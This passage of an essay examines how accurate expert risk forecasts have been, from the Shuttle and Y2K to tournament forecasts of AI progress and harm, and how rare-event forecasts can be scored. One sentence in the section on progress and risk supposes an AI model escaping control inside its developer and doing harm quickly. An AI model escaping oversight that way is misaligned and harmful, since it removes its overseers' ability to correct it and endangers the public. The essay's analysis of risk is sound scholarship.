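The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the high figures and management gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that if management was right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

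NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions between 1981 and 2011 and lost two, Challenger on the 25th flight and Columbia in 2003, or about one in 68. Two losses are too few to fix the rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 falls within that range and implied a 39% chance of two or more losses. The managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 implied a chance of about one in a million, an unusually clear failure for a forecast of an unlikely event.

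NASA's range safety officer, whose job was to protect people on the ground, estimated the Shuttle's risk from the record of earlier rockets. They had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. Allowing for mature designs and special care lowered the estimate to about 1 in 100. The managers treated a requirement as an estimate, reasoning that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success had to be very close to 100%.

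Each successful flight then made managers more confident in the low number, even when it returned with damage that should have worried them. On some earlier missions, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, once by a third of the way to the seal's centre. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because, in a separate experiment, a seal had failed only when cut all the way to the centre. Challenger was destroyed when one of these seals failed. Feynman objected to the claimed safety factor because the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

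Feynman suggested two explanations for the managers' confidence. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's perfection so that it would keep funding the agency, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their own engineers (reprinted in Laboratorium 2003). In his view, the most serious consequence was that their confidence encouraged ordinary citizens, such as Christa McAuliffe, the schoolteacher who died on Challenger, to fly as if the Shuttle were as safe as an airliner.

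### The millennium bug

Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so in January 2000 they might read "00" as 1900. People called this problem the millennium bug, or Y2K.

The most widely quoted Y2K forecasts came from consulting firms. Computerworld's *Japan, China face Y2K crunch* reported that the Gartner Group expected about 40% of companies worldwide to suffer a failure in an essential system. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'*, Gartner expected such failures at 15% of American companies, half of Japanese ones and at least two thirds of those in China and Russia. Another firm, Forrester, predicted serious failures at 300 of the world's largest corporations, according to Archives of IT.

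Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, was one of the few forecasters who gave probabilities for how the millennium bug would affect a whole country. In July 1998 he put the chance of serious national disruption in Britain, such as power cuts of more than 48 hours, at 5%, and the chance of lesser but significant disruption at 15%. He gave a 60% chance of indirect harm from business failures abroad and a 20% chance of no measurable damage to the economy. Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, described these estimates as typical of engineers' opinion at the time.

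The US Commerce Department estimated that organisations spent about $100 billion on repairs in the United States, including some $8.5 billion by the federal government. Worldwide estimates range from $200 billion to $500 billion. The cost forecasts were also wrong, some too high and others too low. Some consultants said in 1996 that the United States might have to spend $300 billion, according to Nextgov (1999), while the federal government's own first budget was under $3 billion.

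*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists delayed Medicare payments, double billing by credit card companies, a degraded spy satellite system and hundreds of other faults, none of which caused serious disruption. Gartner's percentages can't be scored exactly because nobody counted how many companies lost an essential system. The result also depends heavily on what counts as a failure, since surveys before the date found that over 70% of companies had already had some Y2K fault, though the public had noticed almost none of them.

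The economist John Quiggin argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that the alarm over the Y2K bug was exaggerated and most of the money spent on it was wasted. His evidence comes mainly from places that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K committee first met in February 1999, eleven months before the deadline, and Italy came through about as well as Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion. Many small businesses in the United States had not prepared either. He also notes that many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, some of them poorly prepared, and no critical system failed. For most systems, then, waiting and fixing whatever broke would have been enough.

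John Koskinen, who coordinated the White House's Y2K work, took the opposite view in an interview with the Office of International Information Programs, *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000). Koskinen said that without the repairs, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January and banks would have struggled to calculate what they were owed. Los Angeles County estimated that about 60% of its intelligent systems would have stopped. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes how Chrysler turned the clocks at an assembly plant forward to 31 December 1999. The security system let nobody in or out, and the time clocks needed to pay staff stopped working.

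The comparison between countries is the best evidence available, but it is hard to interpret. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up with UN and World Bank support, adjusted spending in each of 50 countries for the number of automated systems. The resulting index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, with no significant difference in outcomes. But the centre argued that late starters had got the same repairs more cheaply. Fixing a line of code cost $1 to $2 in 1996 and a few cents by the end, and early starters had already learned which equipment didn't need fixing. Many late starters also worked fast. Computerworld's *Y2K effects last throughout 2000* (1999) reported that Gartner saw some of the most progress that year in China, Kenya and Chile. Others simply set their computers' clocks back.

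Quiggin answers some of these objections. He argues that computers were widespread in Italy, and that countries with older equipment should have had more instances of the bug. He adds that if borrowing other people's work was so effective, Australia could have done it too. This last reply is weaker than it sounds, because someone had to do the work first.

The two sides are partly talking about different machines. Large financial systems constantly calculate with dates, and the bug was certainly real there. The major banks spent years on repairs, however, so there is no unprepared group to compare them with. For small organisations, the sceptics have much stronger evidence than the other side. Anderson went through returns from more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges at Cambridge, covering everything from hospital equipment to catering. He found no bug that would have seriously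 affected the university's operations, even if everyone had ignored it until January.

Y2K forecasts were most wrong about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, power stations and factory equipment. The fear that whole societies would stop working depended heavily on these chips failing. According to the Senate Special Committee, analysts projected in late 1998 and early 1999 that 2% to 3% of them would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 10% used dates and 4% of those, about three controllers, had a fault.

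Anderson had forecast only a 20% chance of the outcome that came closest to what happened. In 1996 the millennium bug was one reason Anderson bought a secluded country house with a well. By December 1999, after looking at real systems, Anderson was much less worried and had not got round to fixing the well, which had broken.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Some people who had worked on the problem thought the publicity had helped. Communications of the ACM's *A Tale of Two Thousands* argues that serious disruption could have occurred if the media hype had not spurred so much progress in the last six months. If people act on a forecast like this and remove the danger, the forecaster can look foolish even though the warning was useful.

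A forecast of disaster is hard to score when people act to prevent it, because the outcome may not show how great the original danger was. Suppose one engineer thinks a bank's unrepaired software has a 90% chance of failing and another thinks 5%, and both believe that a repair would cut the chance to 1%. If the bank makes the repair and nothing goes wrong, the result doesn't show which engineer was right about the unrepaired software, because both expected the repaired software to work.

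It helps to ask for two forecasts, one assuming no further action and one assuming that the planned work goes ahead. Koskinen in effect gave both. The first was that the world as we knew it would end if people did no more than they had done by early 1998. Nobody can score that forecast, because people did do more. The second, the federal government's prediction that no failure would affect an entire nation, came true.

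The forecast of what would happen if nobody acted can still be partly tested, though only indirectly. Chrysler's experiment tested what would happen in one building. At Cambridge, Anderson asked what each bug would have done if nobody had found it. Countries and companies that ignore a warning provide another test, as long as someone checks what they actually did.

Successful prevention should not be used to excuse every failed forecast, and it is a weaker excuse for the later ones. Gartner's figures for China and Russia came out in January 1999, when both countries still had almost a year to act. As late as September, a Senate panel was especially concerned about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. In November the State Department issued a travel advisory for Russia and three of its neighbours. These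 later warnings took account of how little those countries had done, and left them only weeks to do more. Hurried repairs may explain some of the error, but much of the rest came from ignorance. The Senate Special Committee later conceded that Americans had known little about how automated other countries' power and telephone systems were.

### What the forecasters stood to lose

In all three cases, somebody had a reason to want a particular number. The Atomic Energy Commission, which commissioned Rasmussen's study, had spent decades both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* says that the Commission kept an earlier risk study from the public until someone leaked it in 1973. NASA's managers needed Congress to keep funding the Shuttle. With Y2K, the incentive was to overstate the risk instead. Crooked Timber's *An echo of Y2K*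 (2009) criticizes governments for relying on anecdotes and on consultants with "an obvious axe to grind". Koskinen disputed how much the consultants mattered, since many companies and agencies had done the work with their own staff.

Quiggin blames managers' incentives more than he blames consultants. A manager who spent too much on Y2K ran almost no risk, because if nothing happened, he or she could say that the spending had worked. A manager who spent too little and had a failure could expect blame and, in the United States, a lawsuit. Even people who privately doubted the danger had reason to keep quiet. Umpleby, a management scholar, reports that the head of a large British Y2K project expected small effects but did not tell top managers, for fear of losing their support for the repairs.

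So it helps to ask which mistake would have hurt the forecaster more. The national Y2K coordinators were unusual in having reasons to avoid both, because they would have to answer for a false reassurance and also had to prevent a panic. The International Y2K Cooperation Center found their predictions almost invariably more accurate than those of outside organisations, which had dismissed the coordinators' forecasts as self-serving. The centre worked for those coordinators, so its praise should be discounted somewhat, but with the Shuttle, too, the people nearest the hardware gave the most accurate estimates.

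### The trouble with famous cases

These three examples don't give a reliable error rate for expert forecasts. People still discuss the Shuttle estimates because two crews died, and they remember Y2K because so much money was spent preparing for an event that didn't happen. An engineer who correctly put a risk at 1 in 500 and then saw nothing happen for thirty years, or one who was wrong about a machine that was never built, would not prompt an inquiry. The famous cases therefore probably make experts look worse than they are, but we can't tell from these cases by how much.

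A better method is to collect many forecasts by a fixed rule and then check all of them. Steffen Foss Hansen and two colleagues did something close to this in 2007 for warnings about health and the environment. They gathered 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms and judged that only four really were, meaning that a government had regulated a danger that turned out not to exist. Many of the others were real risks or were still unsettled. This is evidence against treating Y2K as the typical warning. But the study covered only alarms that someone had already called false, and few of them came with a probability. Because it included only alarms, it also cannot show how often experts failed to warn of a real danger.

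## How accurate have expert forecasts about AI been?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoids the problem with famous cases, because its organisers wrote the questions in 2022 and later graded every one that had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on subjects from AI benchmarks and renewable energy to nuclear and biological weapons. Some of LEAP's newer forecasts are now old enough to check too.

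Most forecasts with known answers are about what AI can do. Forecasts of the harm it will cause are fewer and harder to grade, and so far they have been wrong in different ways.

### The tournament's first results

Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, around the 3rd percentile.

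However, the typical participant did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A good score on such questions is weak evidence of foresight, because someone who answers "no" to every question about a disaster will look accurate in almost every year without being able to warn of the disaster that does happen.

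*Pooling* combines several people's forecasts into one by a stated rule. A simple form of it, taking the median of everyone's forecasts, improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift a typical participant to about the 84th percentile. The pooled forecasts may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. Pooling helps because some people guess too high and others too low, so part of the error cancels out. It can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares, and nearly everyone underestimated AI progress.

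The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score that AI reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score that AI reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score that AI reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
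| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 2.3% happen about once in 43 times, so the Olympiad result alone could be bad luck. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck. If the four questions were independent, the outcomes would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But all four results reflect language models improving faster than people expected, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Any single row of the table favours the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

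The tournament ended about a month before ChatGPT came out. This explains some of the error, though the forecasters' task was to predict such changes.

Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their greater accuracy on AI may therefore reflect a tendency among experts to expect rapid progress in their own fields rather than special insight into AI, but 38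 questions are too few to tell.

### What AI can do: the newer forecasts

LEAP's participants already knew that earlier forecasters had underestimated AI. In 2025 Murphy and colleagues asked them whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million per solution since 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040.

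On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with Anthropic's AI model Claude. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the proof the day after the announcement.

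The median expert had given a 10% chance to something that happened more than a year before the deadline. That is a miss, but not an outrageous one. The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter of them had given it at least a 50% chance of happening by 2030, and another quarter had given it 10% or less.

It is less clear whether the question has formally resolved. It requires a credible report by the Clay Mathematics Institute that a solution was found by AI, or by people who testify that AI helped them substantially. A majority of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that the work probably could not have been done without it. The question can resolve without the institute paying out the prize.

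The Clay Mathematics Institute responded to the proof on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute will award the money only once mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. A strict judge might wait until then to count the institute's statement as a report of a solution. The five mathematicians would also have reason to disagree, because in Alpöge's own account the human steered the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

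These details affect how harshly to grade the low forecasts. Many low forecasters pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award, so a "yes" by 2027 or 2030 was almost impossible whatever AI could do. They probably misread the question. Others underestimated what AI could do in mathematics. One mathematician on the panel wrote that current AI seemed unable to do this sort of creative work at all. Another expert cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025, 17 months before the proof, that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems. One high forecaster had named the Riemann hypothesis as especially well suited to exploration with AI.

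LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, provided a quicker test. It used a measure from METR, a research group that tests AI agents on software tasks and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. When the survey opened, the best AI model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

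The forecasters correctly expected the figure to double, but they had allowed eight months for it. Their medians would be correct only if the best result rose by about another 10% in the rest of the year. The jump slightly overstates the speed of progress, because it came when METR tested a particular model, and the research behind it took longer than 18 days.

In the same survey, the median expert predicted that AI would manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate in 2030, and the median superforecaster predicted 2028. One LEAP participant had calculated from METR's results in 2025 that task length was increasing four- to tenfold every year, and Murphy and colleagues thought the true rate was probably in that range. Even a fourfold yearly increase would take the record from 3.1 hours to eight in about eight months, so the experts' date implies that progress will slow greatly. It may,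 but the forecasters who assumed a slowdown in 2022 were wrong.

Some forecasts have held up better. For the end of 2025, the median expert predicted a score of 31% on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days. In December 2025, OpenAI reported a score of about 40% for its model GPT-5.2. The prediction was again too low, but the median expert had also given a one-in-four chance of a score above 41%, so 40% was well within what the experts thought could happen.

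Changes in the panel's forecasts also hint at bias. If forecasts are well calibrated, new information should push them down about as often as up. LEAP's panelists forecast twice, nine months apart, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people barely changed their forecasts, but 15% raised theirs by more than a point, while 11% lowered theirs by that much. One small rise could be a response to news, but several in a row would suggest that the panel's initial forecasts tend to be too low.

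The highest forecast is not always the most accurate. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Anthropic's chief executive forecast that AI would write 90% of American code within six months, which one LEAP expert called "a fantastic dud". The leaders of AI companies have a reason to make their products sound powerful, and at least some of their short-run forecasts have overestimated progress as badly as the superforecasters underestimated it.

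### What harm AI will do

Warnings about the 2024 elections were among the first prominent forecasts of AI harm whose target date has passed. That January, the World Economic Forum published a survey of about 1,500 experts, who ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. The Forum stressed that AI made false content easier to produce and that billions of people were about to vote. The same month, thousands of New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

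By the end of the year there was little sign that AI had changed a major election result. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had found about elections, politics and social topics. Kapoor and Narayanan, the sceptics of extinction forecasts, examined 78 election deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive. They argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

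This evidence has gaps. Meta was reporting on its own platforms, and nobody can rule out a small effect in a close race. The forecasts also can't be scored, because the experts ranked risks by severity and gave no probability of a defined event. Convincing fakes did become cheap to make, as the experts warned, but the expected damage mostly didn't follow, perhaps because voters already saw plenty of false claims and are hard to persuade with one more.

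Cybercrime should offer a better test, because the FBI publishes total reported losses every year. It will probably release the 2026 total in the spring of 2027. Reported losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. Until the 2026 total is available, the table compares the median forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from LEAP's experts with what losses would be if that growth continued.

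| Year | Experts, slow AI progress | Experts, rapid AI progress | Growth of 27% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

The experts expect lower losses by 2031 than the trend implies, even if AI progress is rapid. They may be right, since fast growth rarely lasts. They also gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more if progress is rapid. But simple trend extrapolation did at least as well as the XPT's participants, so the experts need a good reason to forecast losses below the trend.

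The official total for 2026 won't show whether the forecasts were accurate. Each forecast assumes a certain pace of AI progress up to 2030, and nobody will know until then which assumption was right. The FBI's figure also counts what victims report, including a great deal of fraud that needs no AI. The public tracker of AI-assisted hacking doesn't help, because it counts attacks rather than dollars.

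The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of AI and biological risk is the clearest example of why the accuracy of capability forecasts and harm forecasts should be judged separately. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave 0.3%, but 1.5% if an AI model matched a team of leading virologists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Most of the experts expected no model to do that before 2030. When the institute checked with SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, it found that a model OpenAI had released in April 2025 had already matched such a team.

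The experts were wrong about the capability by at least five years. It is almost impossible to tell from events whether they were wrong about the danger, because a year without such an epidemic is very likely whether the yearly risk is 0.3% (a 99.7% chance) or 1.5% (a 98.5% chance).

An experiment can test one step towards such a harm. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a set of biology tasks. Some could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the others completed the core set, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Pooling the results across tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible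 range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is good evidence that, in 2025, help from a model that scored well on a written test did not make beginners competent at laboratory work. It provides little evidence about people who already have training, who may matter more for the risk the experts had in mind, and none about the models of late 2026. It can't confirm or refute the 1.5% forecast, because the chance of an epidemic also depends on how many people would try to cause one and what would stop them.

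### Does underestimating progress mean underestimating risk?

Experts have underestimated how quickly AI would improve, and some people conclude that they must have underestimated the danger too. The best support for this argument is that LEAP's median expert thinks an AI catastrophe this century is five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow. The Forecasting Research Institute found that optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed this is because faster progress gives governments and society less time to adapt. If these experts underestimate the chance of rapid progress, their overall estimate of the risk is too low, even if they are right about everything else.

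A very large mistake about the speed of AI progress makes the estimated risk only a little more than twice as high. The experts' median risk estimates for 2100 are 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. On those figures, someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress an 80% chance should put the overall risk at 3.6%. If the chance of rapid progress is really 80%, the risk rises to 8.4%. Most of the disagreement between someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% must therefore come from something other than their views on the speed of progress.

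In the biological study, experts said they would raise their risk estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI passed a certain test. AI had already passed it, so consistency seems to require them to adopt the higher estimate.

They have a possible defence, because when AI passes a test years early, it may mean either that AI is more dangerous than expected or that the test was a worse guide to danger than expected. The trial with novices is some evidence for the second conclusion. But forecasters can use this reasoning to dismiss too much evidence. LEAP's participants knew about AI's Olympiad gold medals when they answered the Millennium Prize question, but some discounted them. One mathematician objected that the Olympiad gives gifted school students an afternoon to solve problems with known techniques, while a Millennium Prize Problem can take a whole career. That distinction was sound, but AI still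 went from Olympiad gold to a Millennium Prize Problem in 16 months.

One argument against the inference is that a capability does no harm until someone uses it, or an AI system acts on it, and the available defences fail. Many LEAP participants expected AI to spread slowly through the economy because of unreliable systems, high costs and old equipment. Murphy and colleagues quote one participant who suspected that thousands of bottlenecks would become visible only as everything around them sped up. If companies are slow to put AI in charge of power grids, for example, it has fewer chances to cause a blackout.

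The harm AI causes also depends on defences, and the panel disagreed about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Those who forecast high cybercrime losses argued that attackers gain more, because defenders have to protect ageing computer systems and people remain easy to fool. Some participants expected smaller AI disasters to lead to protective rules long before one killed a tenth of humanity. Anthropic had already chosen to hold back its Mythos model, which some on the panel took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived and others as a sign that companies would restrain themselves voluntarily.

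In the XPT, the more accurate forecasters did not tend to be more worried about the long run. One might also expect them to be if misjudging progress were the main reason for misjudging risk. This is weak evidence against that explanation, since only a few of the 38 questions were about AI.

Slow adoption and good defences offer the most protection when an attack has to work on many people, as with election propaganda, or when organisations must first choose to rely on AI. They offer much less when one capable group or one AI system could do the damage alone. A model that escapes control inside the company that built it could do harm before the rest of the economy adopts it, and if it moves quickly, there may be no smaller disaster beforehand to warn anyone. For harms like these, an expert who expected the capability years later than it arrived has probably also underestimated the risk.

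## Can skill at forecasting rare events be measured?

The XPT's AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 about eight times as high as its superforecasters did. Which group was closer may not be settled until 2100. Their records on other unlikely events could be compared sooner, but anyone can earn a good record on those by answering "no" every time.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. Their calculation greatly overstates the difficulty, but even after a correction, the smallest probabilities can't be tested this way.

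### Two ways to score a forecast

A *scoring rule* is a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known. The *Brier score* is (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecast and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The *logarithmic score* is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. The same forecast scores 0.105 if the event happens and 2.30 if it doesn't. Under both rules, lower scores are better, and forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

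Suppose three engineers estimate the chance that a particular dam will fail this year.

| Forecast | Brier score if the dam holds | Brier score if it fails | Logarithmic score if the dam holds | Logarithmic score if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| One in a million | almost 0 | almost 1 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

If the dam fails, the Brier score hardly separates the engineer who said 1% from the one who said one in a million, while the logarithmic score puts them 9.2 points apart. Each time a dam holds, the second engineer scores only 0.01 points better than the first, so it would take about 900 sound dams to make up for one failure. An engineer who had said 0% for the failed dam would get an infinitely bad logarithmic score, which no later forecasts could offset.

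Narayanan and Kapoor think this gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. They argue that when a forecaster is very unsure of a risk and has a range of estimates in mind, it is rational to report the higher end. In a footnote, they say more precisely that the forecaster should report the mean of the range. If the range runs from one in a million to 10%, with every order of magnitude equally likely, the median is about 0.03% but the mean is 0.87%.

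A forecaster who reports the mean isn't exaggerating, though. If a bag of 100 balls is equally likely to contain no red balls or two, the chance of drawing a red one is 1%, and someone who says 1% is right. Reporting a number above the mean would worsen the expected score. But the mean depends heavily on the top of the range, which is often a guess. If the forecaster's range stopped at 1% instead of 10%, the mean would fall from 0.87% to 0.11%.

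### A perfect forecaster and a cautious one

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who face events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F reports the true probability of every event. G does the same, except that G reports 1% for any event less likely than that. They say it would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

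Their footnote gives the reasoning. G's minimum forecast is ε, which here is 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on events less likely than ε, which make up a fraction ε of all events. On these events, G's expected score is worse by an amount proportional to ε under the logarithmic rule and to ε² under the Brier rule. Averaged over all events, the gap is on the order of ε² (roughly 0.0001) under the logarithmic rule and ε³ (roughly 0.000001) under the Brier rule.

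Luck moves the scores much more than that. The variance of a single score is about 0.1 (see footnote), so the average of *N* scores has a standard error of √(0.1/*N*). This error must be smaller than the gap for the gap to show, which requires an *N* of around 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score (a hundred million) and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score (a trillion). These are orders of magnitude, and including the constants gives about two billion and two trillion.

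But in this thought experiment F and G forecast different events, and most of the noise comes from one of them happening to get easier questions or luckier outcomes. Tournaments usually give everyone the same questions. F and G would then make identical forecasts, and get identical scores, on every event with a true probability above 1%. Luck on those questions would cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other.

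Only questions with a true probability *p* below ε still matter. Under the logarithmic rule, F outscores G on such a question by about ε − *p* if the event doesn't happen, and G outscores F by ln(ε/*p*) if it does. F's expected gain is therefore about ε − *p* − *p* ln(ε/*p*), which averages ε/4 over all values of *p* between 0 and ε. The variance of the gain is also about ε/4, almost entirely from the few events that happen.

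After *n* such questions, F's expected lead is *n*ε/4, with a standard deviation of √(*n*ε/4). On a normal approximation, F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the expected lead reaches 1.645 standard deviations. That takes 10.8/ε questions, or about 1,100 when ε is 1%. If the tournament also includes likelier events in the original proportions, only one question in a hundred is this unlikely, so the tournament needs about 110,000 questions in total.

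The normal approximation slightly underestimates the number of questions needed, because only five or six of the 1,100 events would happen. A Poisson distribution suits such small counts better and raises the requirement to about 13.7/ε, which is 1,370 unlikely questions or 137,000 mixed ones. The same method gives about 10/ε for the Brier score, or 1,000 unlikely questions, so the Brier score's enormous disadvantage also disappears.

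A simple count also shows why so few are enough. G gives a 1% chance on all 1,370 questions, which implies about 14 events, but only about seven happen. Anyone checking G's calibration would start to notice that its forecasts are too high.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that systematic overestimation of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable". That claim is too strong for a forecaster who never goes below 1%. A tournament with 1,370 questions about unlikely events would be feasible, though it would be a big project, since the XPT had only 172 questions of all kinds. Comparing real forecasters would take more questions than comparing F and G, because real forecasters don't know the true probabilities and would also disagree about likelier events. Organisers could remove much of this extra noise by scoring the unlikely questions separately.

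### Why one in a million is out of reach

Narayanan and Kapoor also compare a forecaster who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1% with one who puts it at one in a million. Suppose each had given the same estimate for 300 other independent events. If none of the events happened, that would suggest the first forecaster's estimates were too high, because if each event had a 1% chance, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened.

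That would not show that the second forecaster was right, because all 300 questions would also be likely (74%) to pass without an event if every risk were one in a thousand. To show with 95% confidence that the average risk is at most one in a million, a tournament would need about three million questions without an event. No tournament could check the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2030, which was one in a million.

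Grading mistakes would spoil the test anyway. Even professional forecasting sites have to cancel some questions because people dispute the outcome. If judges wrongly marked one question in 10,000 as "yes", three million questions would have about 300 false "yes" results, compared with three real ones if the forecaster was right.

The 300 questions also have to resemble questions about AI disasters. A record on dam failures and coups might show that someone handles small probabilities well without showing that they understand AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's record doesn't make this credible, because elections are nothing like alien landings. This objection is stronger than the one about F and G, and asking more questions doesn't resolve it.

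### Paying forecasters to predict each other

The XPT's organisers relied on reciprocal scoring for questions about 2100. Karger, Monrad and colleagues had proposed this method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that nobody can grade. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two separate groups, and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median.

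Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other can lead them all to settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie are estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. In each case, no one would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always works hard, and they expect hard work to lead everyone to the same figure, their best plan is to work hard too.

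In June 2021 the researchers tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online. They asked ten questions about things such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices on 30 June, less than four weeks away. One group could win $100 for being accurate, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group only by lottery.

On the main measure, the people paid to match the panel were about as accurate as those paid for accuracy, and both groups beat the control group. The matching group spent a median of 44 minutes on the survey, compared with 37 in the control group. On a second measure, which graded the whole range of outcomes each person thought possible, the people paid for accuracy did slightly better than the matching group.

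This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder. It is weaker evidence about questions like the XPT's, partly because oil prices are an easier subject than extinction. The superforecasters on the panel were also competing for an accuracy prize, so the matching group was predicting the forecasts of people who had a reason to get the answer right, whereas nobody's reward depended on the truth for the XPT's questions about 2100.

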